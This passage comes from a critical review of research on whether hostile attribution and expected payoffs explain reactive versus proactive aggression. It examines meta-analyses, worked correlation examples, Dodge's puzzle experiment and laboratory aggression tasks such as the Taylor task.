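where *r*ₚ and *r*ᵣ are the belief's ordinary correlations with proactive and reactive aggression, and *r*ₚᵣ is the correlation between the two kinds. Suppose that, among 100 boys, expecting good results correlates 0.30 with proactive aggression and 0.20 with reactive aggression. Suppose also that the two kinds correlate 0.70, which is the average for questionnaires. These numbers are invented apart from the last. The unique association with proactive aggression is then (0.30 − 0.14) / 0.51, or 0.31. For reactive aggression it is (0.20 − 0.21) / 0.51, or −0.02.

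The unique associations make a modest gap between two correlations, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100, look like the difference between a clear relation and none. Someone who read only the unique associations would also miss that the reactively aggressive boys in this example expected somewhat more benefit from aggression than other boys did.

Elowsky and colleagues found a sign of such expectations in adolescents with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggressive or antisocial behaviour. The more irritable adolescents expected more strongly that aggression would bring dominance and force others to respect them, and they also valued those results more. Irritability is not the same as reactive aggression, but it is closely related to the anger that usually accompanies such aggression. Prediction 4 may therefore hold for toys and money but not for respect.

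It is also unclear how much these stated expectations guide behaviour. Matthys and Schutter describe decision-making research in which the brains of children with conduct disorder responded less to reward than those of other children. If expected rewards guide these children's choices less, some of their aggression may be less calculated than it looks, even when they sincerely tell an interviewer that hitting works.

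### Expecting success and not minding the harm

Someone may choose aggression because he overestimates its chances of success or because he cares little about what it does to other people. Boldizar and colleagues separated these two explanations in a 1989 study of children in grades three to six. Aggressive children valued some of the rewards of aggression more than their less aggressive classmates did, and were less concerned about the damage it might do and about punishment.

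Earlier work by Slaby and Guerra had suggested a mistaken belief instead. They found that violent young offenders were more likely than less aggressive high-school students to think that aggression does not make the victim suffer. This belief is an outcome expectancy, and telling the offender how much the victim was hurt might in principle correct it. The same information would do little to change the behavior of someone who already knows that the victim suffers and does not care.

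Pardini's study of delinquent adolescents supports the second explanation for those with more callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of empathy and guilt. Their expectations that a victim would suffer were similar to those of other adolescents, but the suffering concerned them less. In a sample studied by Elowsky and colleagues, young people with more of these traits also cared less about the victim's suffering, but they were less likely to expect it. Low concern is the safer conclusion because both studies found it.

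Arsenio and colleagues (2009) connected low moral concern more specifically with proactive aggression. Adolescents with higher proactive scores tended to deny or play down the consequences of their aggression for others. Reactively aggressive adolescents had trouble judging social cues, but they still thought it unfair to harm someone on purpose. This makes sense if they see their own aggression as a fair response to an attack.

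*Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* reports a compatible result for empathy. In a sample of 241, proactive aggression, age and gender explained about 46% of the variation in reactive aggression, with nearly all of that coming from proactive aggression. Measures of empathy explained only another 1%, which was not significant.

The original claim about proactive aggression is therefore incomplete. Proactively aggressive young people tend to expect more benefit from aggression, but some may differ from their peers mainly in caring less about the harm it causes.

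### Judgements about particular classmates

Most of these studies used stories about an imaginary peer, but Peets (2008), in *Social Cognition and Behavior in Relationship Context*, used the names of real classmates. In one of her studies, 209 Finnish fifth-graders answered the same questions about a classmate they liked, one they disliked and one they felt neutral about. In one story, the classmate runs past on a rainy day, hits a puddle and covers the child in mud.

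The children said whether the classmate had been mean. They also said whether pushing the classmate into the puddle would stop further splashing, whether the classmate would like them afterwards, and how easy the push would be. Finally, they reported how often they were reactively and proactively aggressive towards each of the three classmates.

Peets did not find strong support for separate beliefs behind the two kinds of aggression. Among boys, seeing hostility in a particular classmate predicted both reactive and proactive aggression towards him. She notes that the overall pattern was in the expected direction. However, the result for boys would refute prediction 2 if other studies repeated it. A boy may well use threats to get his way with someone he already regards as an enemy.

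The answers about payoffs are even harder to fit into the theory. Children reported the most aggression of both kinds towards classmates they disliked, yet they expected aggression to work less well against them. For example, they were less confident that a push would stop the splashing, perhaps because they knew from experience that it would not. They were more confident, however, that they could carry out the push. Psychologists call this belief self-efficacy and distinguish it from a belief about results.

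Outcome value could explain part of this. Losing an enemy's affection hardly matters compared with losing a friend's, so children might attack an enemy even when they have low hopes of success. Peets did not ask how much the children cared about each result, so her data cannot show whether outcome value played a part.

Her findings also complicate Dodge's second hypothesis, that some children regularly see hostility in others and become aggressive as a result. In this study, 98% of the variation in hostile attribution came from differences between a child's answers about different classmates, and 2% from differences between children. In an earlier study of 144 Estonian children, where she asked about friends, enemies and acquaintances, the figures were 87% and 13%.

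Those percentages somewhat overstate how much a child's answers vary from one classmate to another, because Peets deliberately chose classmates about whom each child felt very differently, and because random error in the answers counts as variation within a child. Still, they contrast sharply with Crick and Dodge's finding that children's answers about imaginary peers were very consistent from one vignette to the next. Peets suggests that aggressive children may be quick to suspect a stranger and then adjust their opinion as they get to know him. If so, vignettes about imaginary peers would exaggerate how broadly these children attribute hostility to others.

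### Newer studies and studies of adults

Recent research often treats hostile attribution and expected payoff as steps in a sequence rather than as rival explanations. *Cognitive pathways to the forms and functions of aggression in adolescence* (2025), for example, tests whether hostile attribution leads to relational aggression directly or through a later judgement of the aggressive response. Adolescents who saw more hostility rated a relationally aggressive response more favourably, and those who rated it more favourably were more often aggressive. Hostile attribution had no direct effect.

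The same pattern appeared for reactive and proactive relational aggression. This agrees with Dodge's view that an angry child must also judge retaliation to be worth it, but it contradicts the prediction that each belief goes with only one kind of aggression. However, an adolescent may rate spreading a rumour favourably because it seems fair or deserved, without expecting it to achieve anything.

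In a longitudinal study that Matthys and Schutter also review, Orue and colleagues examined young people's aggression towards their parents. Adolescents who thought violence was justified later made more hostile attributions and expected better results from aggression, but neither explained why they were more aggressive. The results instead supported the explanation that aggressive responses came to mind more readily. Measuring hostile attribution and expected payoff in one model can therefore show that a third part of the process matters more than either.

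In research on adult partner violence, the later steps of information processing have also explained more than the earlier ones. *Intergenerational Transmission of Family Violence* (2026), a review, describes a study of people who had experienced violence in their families as children. The researchers tested whether four steps of processing explained the link between that experience and later violence towards a partner. Thinking of aggressive responses and evaluating them favourably helped to explain the link, but hostile attribution and taking in cues did not.

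This result suggests that a hostile reading of other people is not the main lasting effect of a violent childhood, at least for violence towards partners. It doesn't show that violent partners mostly act for gain. The study did not separate reactive from proactive violence, and an adult may hit a partner in anger because hitting seems an acceptable way to end an argument.

### Beliefs that experience has taught

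Almost all the correlations so far could also arise because the children's beliefs are accurate. Suppose one boy has pushed classmates ten times and got what he wanted eight times, while a smaller boy has tried ten times and succeeded twice. If both have learned from this, the first will expect aggression to work about 80% of the time and the second about 20%. The first will probably also be more aggressive. An interviewer would find that boys who expect aggression to work are more aggressive, although their expectations are partly a result of how their earlier aggression turned out.

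Aggression often brings rewards. In Dodge and Coie's second study, classmates saw the proactively aggressive boys as leaders. Ojanen and Findley-van Nostrand, whose work Matthys and Schutter review, followed adolescents aged 12 to 14. Among those who particularly wanted status, the more aggressive ones became more popular over time, so adolescents in that group who expect aggression to bring status are correct.

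Hostile attribution can also be accurate. If a boy's classmates bump into him on purpose seven times out of ten, he should guess "on purpose" when he hears an ambiguous story about a bump, though the same answer would be a poor guess for a boy who has only been bumped by accident. Both boys hear the same story, so a researcher who scores the first boy as biased may only be measuring how others treat him. Peets points out that even the term "bias" is controversial for this reason.

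In the play groups, boys whom the others often attacked made more hostile attributions, expected aggression or assertion to turn out badly for them, and were more reactively aggressive. Being attacked by stronger boys could explain all of this, even if the victims saw things accurately. Similarly, in Peets's study, children who reported more attacks from a particular classmate saw more hostility in him and had less hope of stopping him by force.

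Experience at home may teach children both to see hostile intent and to expect aggression to work. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*, which concerns maltreated children, describes a study by Dodge and his colleagues in which physically abused children made more hostile attributions than other children and expected better results from aggression. Four years later, difficulties in judging social situations accounted for 33% of the effect of abuse on aggression. But only three of the seven studies in the review found more hostile attribution in maltreated children, so abuse does not reliably lead to it. Dodge and his colleagues also acknowledged that they had not measured intelligence, which could affect a child's answers.

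Anger could also come before the judgement of intent. *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination Sequentially Mediate the Association* argues that people who are easily angered pay more attention to hostile cues and so are quicker to see hostility in ambiguous acts. If so, being easily angered leads to both the hostile attribution and the aggression, and some of the correlation between them would remain even if the attribution did not itself cause aggression. The sequence can also start with actual rejection. *Explaining the Paradoxical* reports that participants whom peers had rejected attributed more hostile intent to those peers, and that this attribution, rather than anger, statistically explained their greater aggression.

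None of these possibilities means that the beliefs have no effect on behavior. A boy who correctly concludes that a classmate meant to hurt him, and hits back because of it, is acting on judged intent, as the theory claims. The accuracy of the belief matters more for choosing how to intervene, because teaching a bullied boy to assume that bumps are accidents would give him a false belief without stopping the bullying.

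Studies that follow children over time can at least establish what came first. Zelli and colleagues found that third-graders who approved of retaliation were more aggressive in fifth grade. Three factors together accounted for nearly half of this effect: hostile attribution, thinking of aggressive responses, and evaluating those responses favourably. Because the figure combines all three, it doesn't show how much hostile attribution or favourable evaluation contributed separately.

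A closer test comes from Peets, Hodges and Salmivalli (2011), in *Actualization of Social Cognitions into Aggressive Behavior toward Disliked Targets*. They used stories like the one about the puddle to ask 195 children aged 11 and 12 about a classmate each of them disliked. To measure aggression, they asked the disliked classmate how often the child victimised him or her, so different people reported the belief and the behaviour. They measured aggression again a year later and accounted for the starting level.

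Hostile attributions and self-efficacy predicted an increase in aggression, but only among the 110 of 195 children who still disliked the same classmate a year later. Within that group, hostile attribution predicted aggression best in children who were already reactively aggressive, and self-efficacy predicted it best in children who were already proactively aggressive. To measure self-efficacy, the study asked children how easy it would be to push the classmate into a puddle. A child can find that easy without expecting to gain anything from it, so the answers don't show that proactively aggressive children expect to gain from aggression, although other authors have cited the study as evidence that they do.

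The pairing of beliefs with kinds of aggression looks like the one in the theory, but Peets and colleagues predicted only how much aggression the classmate experienced, without separating reactive from proactive. They also looked separately at children whose dislike had lasted. Since a year of fighting is a good reason to keep disliking someone, they may have selected pairs in which the conflict had already got worse. The predictions were also stronger when the disliked classmate was reactively aggressive, and a child who expects hostility from a quick-tempered classmate will often be right.

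## What the pooled studies show about hostile attribution

Most studies comparing reactive with proactive aggression were too small to distinguish a weak relation from none. A meta-analysis can do this better because it averages the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. In the meta-analyses of hostile attribution, aggressive people consistently see more hostility in ambiguous acts than other people do. The theory's more specific claim is that hostile attribution goes with reactive but not proactive aggression. The pooled evidence on this claim is thinner and less favourable than people who cite it often suggest.

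### Reactive aggression compared with aggression in general

In 2002 Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled 41 studies of children. Aggressive children made more hostile attributions than other children, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (*d* = 0.35). With a difference this modest, a randomly chosen aggressive child would score higher for hostile attribution than a randomly chosen nonaggressive child about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was no stronger for reactive aggression, but only four studies addressed that question, and the researchers suggested that this might be too few to reveal a difference.

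*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to 111 studies with 29,272 participants. The overall difference hardly changed, at *d* = 0.33. Effects from unpublished data were if anything larger than the published ones (0.40 against 0.31), which suggests that journals' preference for positive results did not inflate the average.

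Verhoef and colleagues expected hostile attribution to be more strongly linked to reactive aggression than to aggression in general. They found *d* = 0.36 for reactive aggression (26 effects from 18 studies) and 0.33 for general measures, which don't separate types of aggression. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = .602).

The meta-analysis has no separate results for proactive aggression, so it can't show whether hostile attribution goes with proactive aggression as much as with reactive aggression. Whenever a study had measured the two kinds separately, Verhoef and colleagues used only the reactive data, because the theory predicts no relation between hostile attribution and proactive aggression. The proactive data they left out could have tested that prediction.

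Comparing reactive aggression with aggression in general is also a weak test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile attribution correlates 0.20 with reactive aggression and 0.12 with proactive aggression, and that the two kinds correlate 0.60 with each other. If a general measure gives the two kinds equal weight, its correlation with hostile attribution is

*r* (general) = (*r*ᵣ + *r*ₚ) / √(2 + 2*r*ₚᵣ) = 0.32 / √3.2 ≈ 0.18

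where *r*ᵣ and *r*ₚ are the correlations of hostile attribution with reactive and proactive aggression, and *r*ₚᵣ is the correlation between the two kinds. The gap between the two kinds is 0.08, but the gap between reactive and general aggression is only 0.02. Converted to *d*, that is about 0.04, and Verhoef and colleagues found 0.03. They could therefore have got much the same null result even if hostile attribution really were more closely related to reactive aggression.

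Their own explanation is similar. Most aggressive children are reactively aggressive to some extent, so many of the samples assessed with a general measure of aggression may have consisted largely of these children. They also point out that only one of the 26 reactive effects came from children referred to a clinic. That effect was fairly large (*d* = 0.62) but came from a sample of 82.

The results for other children were inconsistent. In ordinary samples, the link was stronger for reactive aggression than for general aggression (0.40 against 0.26). Among children with extreme aggression scores who had not been to a clinic, it was weaker for reactive aggression (0.27 against 0.41). This reversal suggests that the kind of aggression doesn't matter much by itself. Other features of the studies probably matter more, since differences between studies accounted for 69% of the variation.

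### Comparing the two kinds directly

In 2018, Martinelli and colleagues published a systematic review of 27 articles on children and adolescents. Later authors cite it as evidence that hostile attribution is more closely linked to reactive than to proactive aggression, but the review did not average the results, so it gives no estimate of how much closer the link is.

*Hostile attribution bias and aggression in adults* (Klein Tuente, Bogaerts and Veling, 2019) reviewed 25 studies of adults, from students to forensic psychiatric patients. It found small to medium associations between hostile attribution and aggression, though most of the studies measured both at the same time. An association with aggression overall could arise because hostile attribution is associated with both reactive and proactive aggression, or because it is associated only with reactive aggression and many participants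 were reactively aggressive.

*Reading Threat Everywhere* (2026), a review of research on offenders, cites both Verhoef and colleagues and Klein Tuente and colleagues as evidence that hostile biases are consistently linked to reactive aggression. This is accurate but incomplete, because Verhoef and colleagues found nearly the same link with aggression in general in children.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of aggression most directly in *The Role of Parent-Child Attachment, Hostile Attribution Bias in Aggression*, which pools 118 studies of children, adolescents and adults. Some of the studies are about hostile attribution and others are about children's attachment to their parents. Hostile attribution correlated at 0.30 with aggression overall, 0.37 with reactive aggression and 0.32 with proactive aggression. The difference between the reactive and proactive correlations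 was statistically significant (*p* < .001).

Hostile attribution is linked more strongly to reactive aggression than to proactive aggression, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. Its correlation with proactive aggression is also clearly above zero. The overall correlation has a margin of error of about 0.03, and the margin for proactive aggression would have to be roughly ten times that wide to include zero.

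Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that their results confirm the claim that hostile attribution goes *only* with reactive aggression. Their correlations support a much weaker claim, since hostile attribution accounts for about 14% of the differences between people in reactive aggression and about 10% of those in proactive aggression (the squares of the two correlations). The gap between the correlations in Eastern cultures (0.42) and Western ones (0.27) was also about three times as large as the gap between the two kinds of aggression.

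All of these correlations are higher than the one Verhoef and colleagues found, because a *d* of 0.33 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16. One reason is that Xu and colleagues corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. They also included adults and more studies from Eastern cultures. Several of the measures they pooled were self-report questionnaires. Someone willing to admit to suspicious thoughts may be equally willing to admit to fights of any kind, which would raise the correlations with both kinds of aggression.

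### A weaker link or no link

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary correlations, not unique associations. The invented correlations of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.60 can show how much difference this makes.

One way to calculate a unique association is to take the part of a child's reactive score that the proactive score does not predict, and correlate that part with hostile attribution. The formula is

unique association with reactive aggression = (*r*ᵣ − *r*ₚ × *r*ₚᵣ) / √(1 − *r*ₚᵣ²)

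For reactive aggression, this gives (0.20 − 0.072) / 0.80, or 0.16. For proactive aggression, *r*ᵣ and *r*ₚ swap places, which gives (0.12 − 0.12) / 0.80, or 0. (The regression formula used for expected payoff has a different denominator and would give 0.20 and 0.)

The result is zero because 0.12 is exactly 0.20 × 0.60. Children with high proactive scores tend to have high reactive scores too, and children with high reactive scores tend to see more hostility. In this example, these two tendencies fully account for the correlation between hostile attribution and proactive aggression.

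In the example, proactively aggressive children see more hostility than other children do, though the relation is weaker than for reactive aggression. Among children who are equally reactive, proactive aggression has no relation to hostile attribution. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A teacher who wants to know whether the class bully is likely to misread an accident needs the ordinary correlation, because it doesn't adjust for the reactive aggression the bully may also have.

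Small studies can also fail to detect a weaker correlation. If these invented correlations were the true ones, a study of 200 children would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation between hostile attribution and reactive aggression, but only about a 40% chance of finding one with proactive aggression. Many such studies would therefore report that hostile attribution is related to reactive but not proactive aggression, even though it correlates with both. A study would need roughly 950 children to have an 80% chance of showing that the two correlations differ.

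Some researchers have found the pattern the theory predicts. In *Suppressed Attention to Rejection, Ridicule, and Failure Cues*, a study of young people, the tendency to interpret ambiguous social situations as threatening was uniquely related to reactive aggression. The researchers had also expected reactively aggressive participants to pay more attention to signs of rejection and ridicule, but these participants paid less. The tendency to see threat statistically explained the link between reduced attention and reactive aggression.

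Li and Xia (2021), in *攻击动机对特质愤怒与反应性攻击关系的中介作用*, surveyed 1,007 Chinese university students three times and found that hostile attribution predicted later reactive aggression but not later proactive aggression. Moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for harmful acts, predicted both. A sample this large gives better evidence than a small one that hostile attribution does not predict proactive aggression, but the result does not show that its relations to the two kinds of aggression differ.

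The pooled correlations alone do not show whether hostile attribution has a unique association with proactive aggression, because that also depends on how strongly the two kinds of aggression correlate. The unique association is above zero whenever *r*ₚ is greater than *r*ᵣ × *r*ₚᵣ. Here *r*ₚ and *r*ᵣ are the correlations of hostile attribution with proactive and reactive aggression, and *r*ₚᵣ is the correlation between the two kinds of aggression. With the correlations that Xu and colleagues found, the unique association would disappear only if *r*ₚᵣ were about 0.86. In questionnaires, *r*ₚᵣ averages 0.70, which would give unique associations of about 0.21 for reactive and 0.08 for proactive aggression.

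But Xu and colleagues corrected for measurement error, so the 0.70 needs the same correction unless it already includes one. If a fifth of the variation in each aggression score is random error, the corrected correlation between the two kinds of aggression is about 0.88, and the unique association between hostile attribution and proactive aggression is close to zero. These calculations are rough because they combine figures from different sets of studies. The true unique association could well be zero, but could also be small and positive.

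### What removing the overlap can hide

Although unique associations are the fairer test, a unique association of zero is harder to interpret than it looks.

A boy who often thinks that classmates hurt him on purpose may often hit back. If he notices that they then give way to him, he may start threatening them to get what he wants. Hostile attribution has then led to proactive aggression through what he learned by retaliating. If it affects proactive aggression only by this route, and the boy's classmates are like him, the expected correlation between the two is 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.12, as in the example. The unique association between them is therefore zero, even though hostile attribution is one of the causes of proactive aggression.

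The same three correlations could also arise if teachers rated boys who hit back as bullies too, without having seen any bullying. Hostile attribution would then have nothing to do with proactive aggression. If the first explanation is right, teaching the boy to read accidents correctly might stop him from becoming a bully, but if the second is right, there may be no bullying to prevent. We cannot tell from the correlations alone which is right.

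Removing the overlap also changes which children the result applies to. The calculation compares equally reactive children who differ in how proactive they are. Few children are proactively aggressive without also being reactively aggressive, so it mostly compares children who show both kinds with children who show only the reactive kind. A result of zero would therefore be weak evidence about bullies who rarely lose their temper, who are the clearest example of proactive aggression in the theory's sense.

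Measurement error is another difficulty. If a fifth of the variation in each aggression score in the example is random error, correcting for it raises the correlations of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.60 to about 0.22, 0.13 and 0.75. The unique association with reactive aggression rises from 0.16 to about 0.19, while the one with proactive aggression falls from 0 to about −0.05. The negative sign comes entirely from the assumption about measurement error, so it is not good evidence that, among equally reactive children, the more proactive ones see slightly less hostility.

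Removing the overlap between reactive and proactive aggression also doesn't correct for reactive items that describe hostile attribution itself, such as the one about accidents. These items still raise the correlation between hostile attribution and reactive aggression only.

### Stories and real provocations

Verhoef and colleagues pooled studies of children, and almost 98% of the effects came from vignettes. But reactive aggression usually happens when someone is angry, and a child imagining spilt milk in a vignette may be calm. Verhoef and colleagues predicted that the link between hostile attribution and aggression would be stronger in more emotionally engaging situations. They expected strong emotion to make careful thought harder, so that children would fall back on expectations formed in earlier bad experiences.

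They used the way in which children encountered the provocation as a rough measure of emotional engagement.

| How children encountered the provocation | Effects | Children | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with a real peer | 3 | 57 | 1.33 |
| Story they read themselves | 30 | 6,363 | 0.44 |
| Story they heard | 82 | 10,152 | 0.36 |
| Computer game against a supposed peer | 2 | 75 | 0.36 |
| Story they heard, with pictures | 32 | 2,756 | 0.27 |
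| Story acted out with dolls | 3 | 98 | 0.27 |
| Story in pictures | 7 | 1,340 | 0.25 |
| Story on video | 35 | 3,674 | 0.23 |

The effect is much larger with a real peer than with a video. With the video *d* of 0.23, a randomly chosen aggressive child would score higher for hostile attribution than a randomly chosen nonaggressive child about 56% of the time. With the real-peer *d* of 1.33, it would be about 83%. If the larger figure is right, vignettes greatly understate how much aggressive and nonaggressive children differ in judging other people's intentions in real life.

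However, the figure of 1.33 comes from only two studies. If their 57 children were split evenly between an aggressive and a nonaggressive group, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.8 to 1.9, even without allowing for differences between the studies. Both studies involved children with extreme aggression scores, and comparing extremes tends to produce larger differences. The fairest comparison is therefore with other studies of such children, where *d* was 0.64 for stories they read themselves, 0.45 for stories they heard and 0.23 for videos. The effect with a real peer is still about twice the largest of these.

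The rest of the table fits the explanation about emotion less well. Reading a story produced a significantly larger effect than watching one on video, although a filmed provocation would seem at least as engaging as a written one. Children believed their opponent in the computer game was real, yet the game's effect was no larger than that of hearing a story and did not differ significantly from zero. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that children may have seen the opponent's behaviour as legitimate in a racing game. They also had only two effects for the game, both from a single study.

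Children may also be less honest when answering questions about stories. Verhoef and colleagues point out that written vignettes can feel like a school test, which may make children reluctant to give answers that adults would disapprove of. If aggressive children hide their suspicions more than other children do, the vignettes would understate the difference between the two groups. A real provocation might then reveal more of that difference without making anyone's judgement more biased.

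Verhoef and colleagues left out the proactive data, so their figures don't show whether hostile attribution is also more strongly linked to proactive aggression when a real peer is involved. A bully who answers a questionnaire calmly might be just as suspicious as a hot-tempered child when someone knocks over his things. The result with real peers therefore doesn't show that hostile attribution has a special link with reactive aggression, even though being upset is typical of that kind.

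## Experiments that change perceived intent, anger or reward

Children who often see hostility in others are somewhat more aggressive, but hostile classmates or a short temper could explain this just as well as the judgements themselves could. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the supposed cause for people picked at random, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether their aggression changes. If a coin toss decides which children hear a hostile remark, and those children hit back more, their tempers and classmates can't explain the difference.

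Testing the whole theory this way would mean changing perceived intent and expected payoff separately, and measuring both kinds of aggression each time. Changing only one of them is easier, and Dodge began with intent.

### The same loss with three different intentions

The experiment with the overheard crash comes from *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (Dodge, 1980). The boys were aged 7 to 12, and half were chronically aggressive according to their teachers and classmates. Each boy heard one recording, chosen at random. In a third recording, besides the hostile and ambiguous ones, the rival said in a friendly voice that he would help by adding some pieces, and then, after the crash, that he hadn't meant to drop the puzzle. Every boy lost his puzzle and the prize. The experimenter then left him alone with a half-finished puzzle that supposedly belonged to the rival, and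 secretly filmed what he did.

Dodge gives the percentage of boys who retaliated:

| Recording | Aggressive boys | Nonaggressive boys |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 7% |
| Friendly | 0% | 0% |

The loss was the same in every row, so the loss alone can't explain the retaliation. Wrecking the rival's puzzle might also have put a boy back in the running for the prize. Boys who heard the friendly recording had that incentive too, but none of them acted on it.

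But the recordings differed in more than intent. The friendly rival offered help and sounded sorry, while the hostile one said he didn't want the boy to win "that dumb prize". A follower of Berkowitz could say that the hostile remark made the loss more unpleasant, and that this unpleasantness caused the aggression. In Dodge's vignettes, boys interpreted an ambiguous act for themselves. They said they would retaliate 60% of the time when they thought it was hostile and 26% of the time when they thought it was an accident. In the laboratory, the corresponding figure for the friendly rival was zero, perhaps because an audible apology does more than remove the suspicion of malice.

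Dodge puts most weight on the ambiguous recording. He interprets the results as showing that the aggressive boys responded as if the rival had been hostile and the other boys as if he had been friendly. The claim about the aggressive boys seems too strong, since 20% is closer to zero than to 47%. The percentages also fit groups of 15 boys each. If the groups were that size, the gap for the ambiguous recording is three boys against one, and chance would produce a gap at least that big more than half the time. The gap between the hostile and friendly recordings would be 13 boys out of 30 against none, which chance would produce less than once in ten thousand experiments.

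The experiment is strong evidence that boys retaliate when they think someone meant to harm them, but only weak evidence that aggressive boys are quicker to think so. It did not separate reactively aggressive boys from proactively aggressive ones, so it doesn't test whether hostile attribution is unrelated to proactive aggression.

Lin et al. (2024) changed the judgement of intent more directly, in 62 Chinese pupils playing a competitive game against a fictitious opponent. Before each round, the pupil chose how loud a noise the opponent would hear on losing. After the pupil pressed the button, and before the result appeared, the screen showed sentences about the opponent, such as "The other person has hostile intentions toward me" in one condition and "The other person is just cooperating in the game" in the other. The hostile sentences made pupils more suspicious of the opponent, and the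 pupils chose louder noise. The increase was between 0.8 and 1.25 points on a nine-point scale among pupils who anger easily, depending on which of the paper's two sets of averages one uses, and about 0.8 points among the others.

A pupil who reads that the opponent is hostile may guess that the researchers expect him to respond, so some of the increase could come from obedience. Lin et al. also counted all the noise as reactive aggression, although some pupils may just have wanted to unsettle an opponent.

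### What anger does to judgement

If perceived intent leads to aggression partly by making people angry, anger from another source might also lead to aggression, and it might change how people judge intent. Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Negative feelings exacerbate hostile attributions of intent in highly aggressive boys* (2003). They found that highly aggressive boys attributed hostile intent to others more often after the researchers had put them in a bad mood.

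The experiment measured a judgement, so by itself it doesn't link anger to either kind of aggression. It does show that a bad mood can help cause a hostile judgement. Anger can also follow from the judgement, since a boy who is already upset may think a bump was malicious and become angrier.

Julie Hubbard and colleagues (2002) measured children's anger as it happened. Each of 272 eight-year-olds played a game for a prize against another child, who was secretly working with the researchers and won by cheating. Sensors recorded skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Children whose teachers rated them higher on reactive aggression had larger rises in skin conductance and behaved more angrily during the game. Ratings of proactive aggression were not related to skin conductance or angry behavior.

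Teachers' ratings of reactive aggression partly describe a hot temper, so their correlation with angry behaviour is to be expected. The correlation with sweating is better evidence because sweating doesn't depend on a teacher's opinion. But every child in the study faced the same cheating opponent, so the researchers did not vary anger, and the result is still a correlation.

The cheating was also fairly obvious, so a child didn't need to misread anything to conclude that the other player was being unfair. The reactively aggressive children still reacted more strongly, so they may differ from others in how angry they get once they feel wronged, perhaps as much as in how readily they feel wronged. Dodge's experiment is some evidence against this, since aggressive and nonaggressive boys retaliated at similar rates when the rival was plainly hostile. But his groups were small, and spoiling a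 puzzle is a cruder measure than skin conductance.

In adults, too, biased thinking may show in behaviour only under strong provocation. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* reports signs that high provocation strengthens the joint effect of attending to hostile cues and interpreting them as hostile. *The Association Between Emotion, Social Information Processing, and Aggressive Behavior*, a systematic review, found that emotion and social judgement overlap a good deal in explaining aggression, but it found too few suitable studies to say how each affects the other.

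### Games with noise and stolen points

To study proactive aggression in a laboratory, researchers need a situation in which people might harm someone who has done nothing to them. The most common is the Taylor task, which the psychologist Stuart Taylor introduced in 1967. *Identifying cognitive predictors of reactive and proactive aggression* (Brugman, Lobbestael and colleagues, 2015) used a 30-round version with 98 men.

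Each man believes he is competing against someone in the next room, but nobody is there. Before every round, he sets the volume and length of a noise that the other player will hear if the man wins, each from 0 to 10. The loudest setting is 100 decibels, about as loud as a jackhammer a metre away, and the longest lasts five seconds. A rectangle on the screen then turns from yellow to red, and he clicks on it as fast as he can. The computer has fixed every result in advance. For the first six rounds, the supposed opponent sets no noise. In the seventh, the man loses and hears a blast at volume 6, and from then on the opponent always sets some noise.

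Brugman and colleagues count the noise a man sets before that first blast as proactive aggression, because it is unprovoked, and the noise he sets afterwards as reactive. The average volume rose from about 2 before the first blast to just under 4 after it.

The reactive and proactive labels depend on whether a blast came before or after the provocation, which may not match the man's motive. The experimenters told the men that a blast could affect the other player's performance in the next round, so loud noise might help a man win at either stage. Someone who played to win throughout would score high on both reactive and proactive aggression. Brugman and colleagues kept the payoff the same in every round, so their version of the task varied only provocation.

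They then tested whether two measures predicted each score in 83 of the men. The first was how much aggressive words such as "revenge" slowed a man down when he had to name the colour of the letters, a sign that the words caught his attention. The second was how readily he associated himself with aggressive words. Men who were slowed more by aggressive words scored higher on reactive aggression and lower on proactive aggression. Men who more readily associated themselves with aggressive words scored higher only on proactive aggression.

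This support for the theory is indirect, because neither predictor is a judgement of intent or an expectation of payoff. Brugman and colleagues chose them as signs of earlier and later steps in social information processing. They also calculated the two aggression scores by a method that keeps them uncorrelated, so the lack of correlation is not evidence of whether the two kinds of aggression are independent.

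A later study, *Cognitive predictors of reactive and proactive aggression in a forensic sample* (Brugman, Lobbestael and colleagues, 2018), compared these men with 80 psychiatric patients, most of them in secure hospitals for offenders. It also measured how readily each man read aggression into ambiguous sentences, which is closer to hostile attribution than the earlier measures were. Among the ordinary men, this predicted reactive but not proactive aggression, consistent with the theory. Among the patients it predicted neither. The sentences may have been too hard for some patients, who had much less education, and the measure was not very reliable in either group. In the new analysis, attention to aggressive words no longer predicted reactive aggression even in the ordinary men, so at least that part of the earlier pattern was fragile.

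The Point Subtraction task replaces noise with money. Pressing one button many times earns the participant points that are worth cash. Pressing a second takes points away from another player, who is again fictitious, and a third protects the participant's own points. Every so often, the screen shows that the other player has taken some of the participant's points. In the standard version, the participant doesn't keep the points he takes, so retaliating only takes up time he could have spent earning. That seems to make the task a purer measure of retaliation than the Taylor task. But in many versions, taking points also stops the thefts for a while, so retaliating has a practical benefit.

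Letting participants keep what they take turns this into a test of profitable aggression, because stealing then earns them points even when the other player has never taken any of theirs. An experimenter can switch provocation and profit on and off independently to see the effect of each. Other researchers have changed the tasks to make them more convincing. *The Game Within the Game*, a study of how participants' beliefs affect experiments on violent video games, had players solve riddles instead of clicking on a shape, so that losing would seem plausible even to people who were sure of their answer. *Executive (Dys)Functioning and Impulsivity as Possible Vulnerability Factors for Aggression* (2016) let patients hit a punching dummy that harassed them, a task that measures only provoked aggression.

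### When the payoff changes and nobody is provoked

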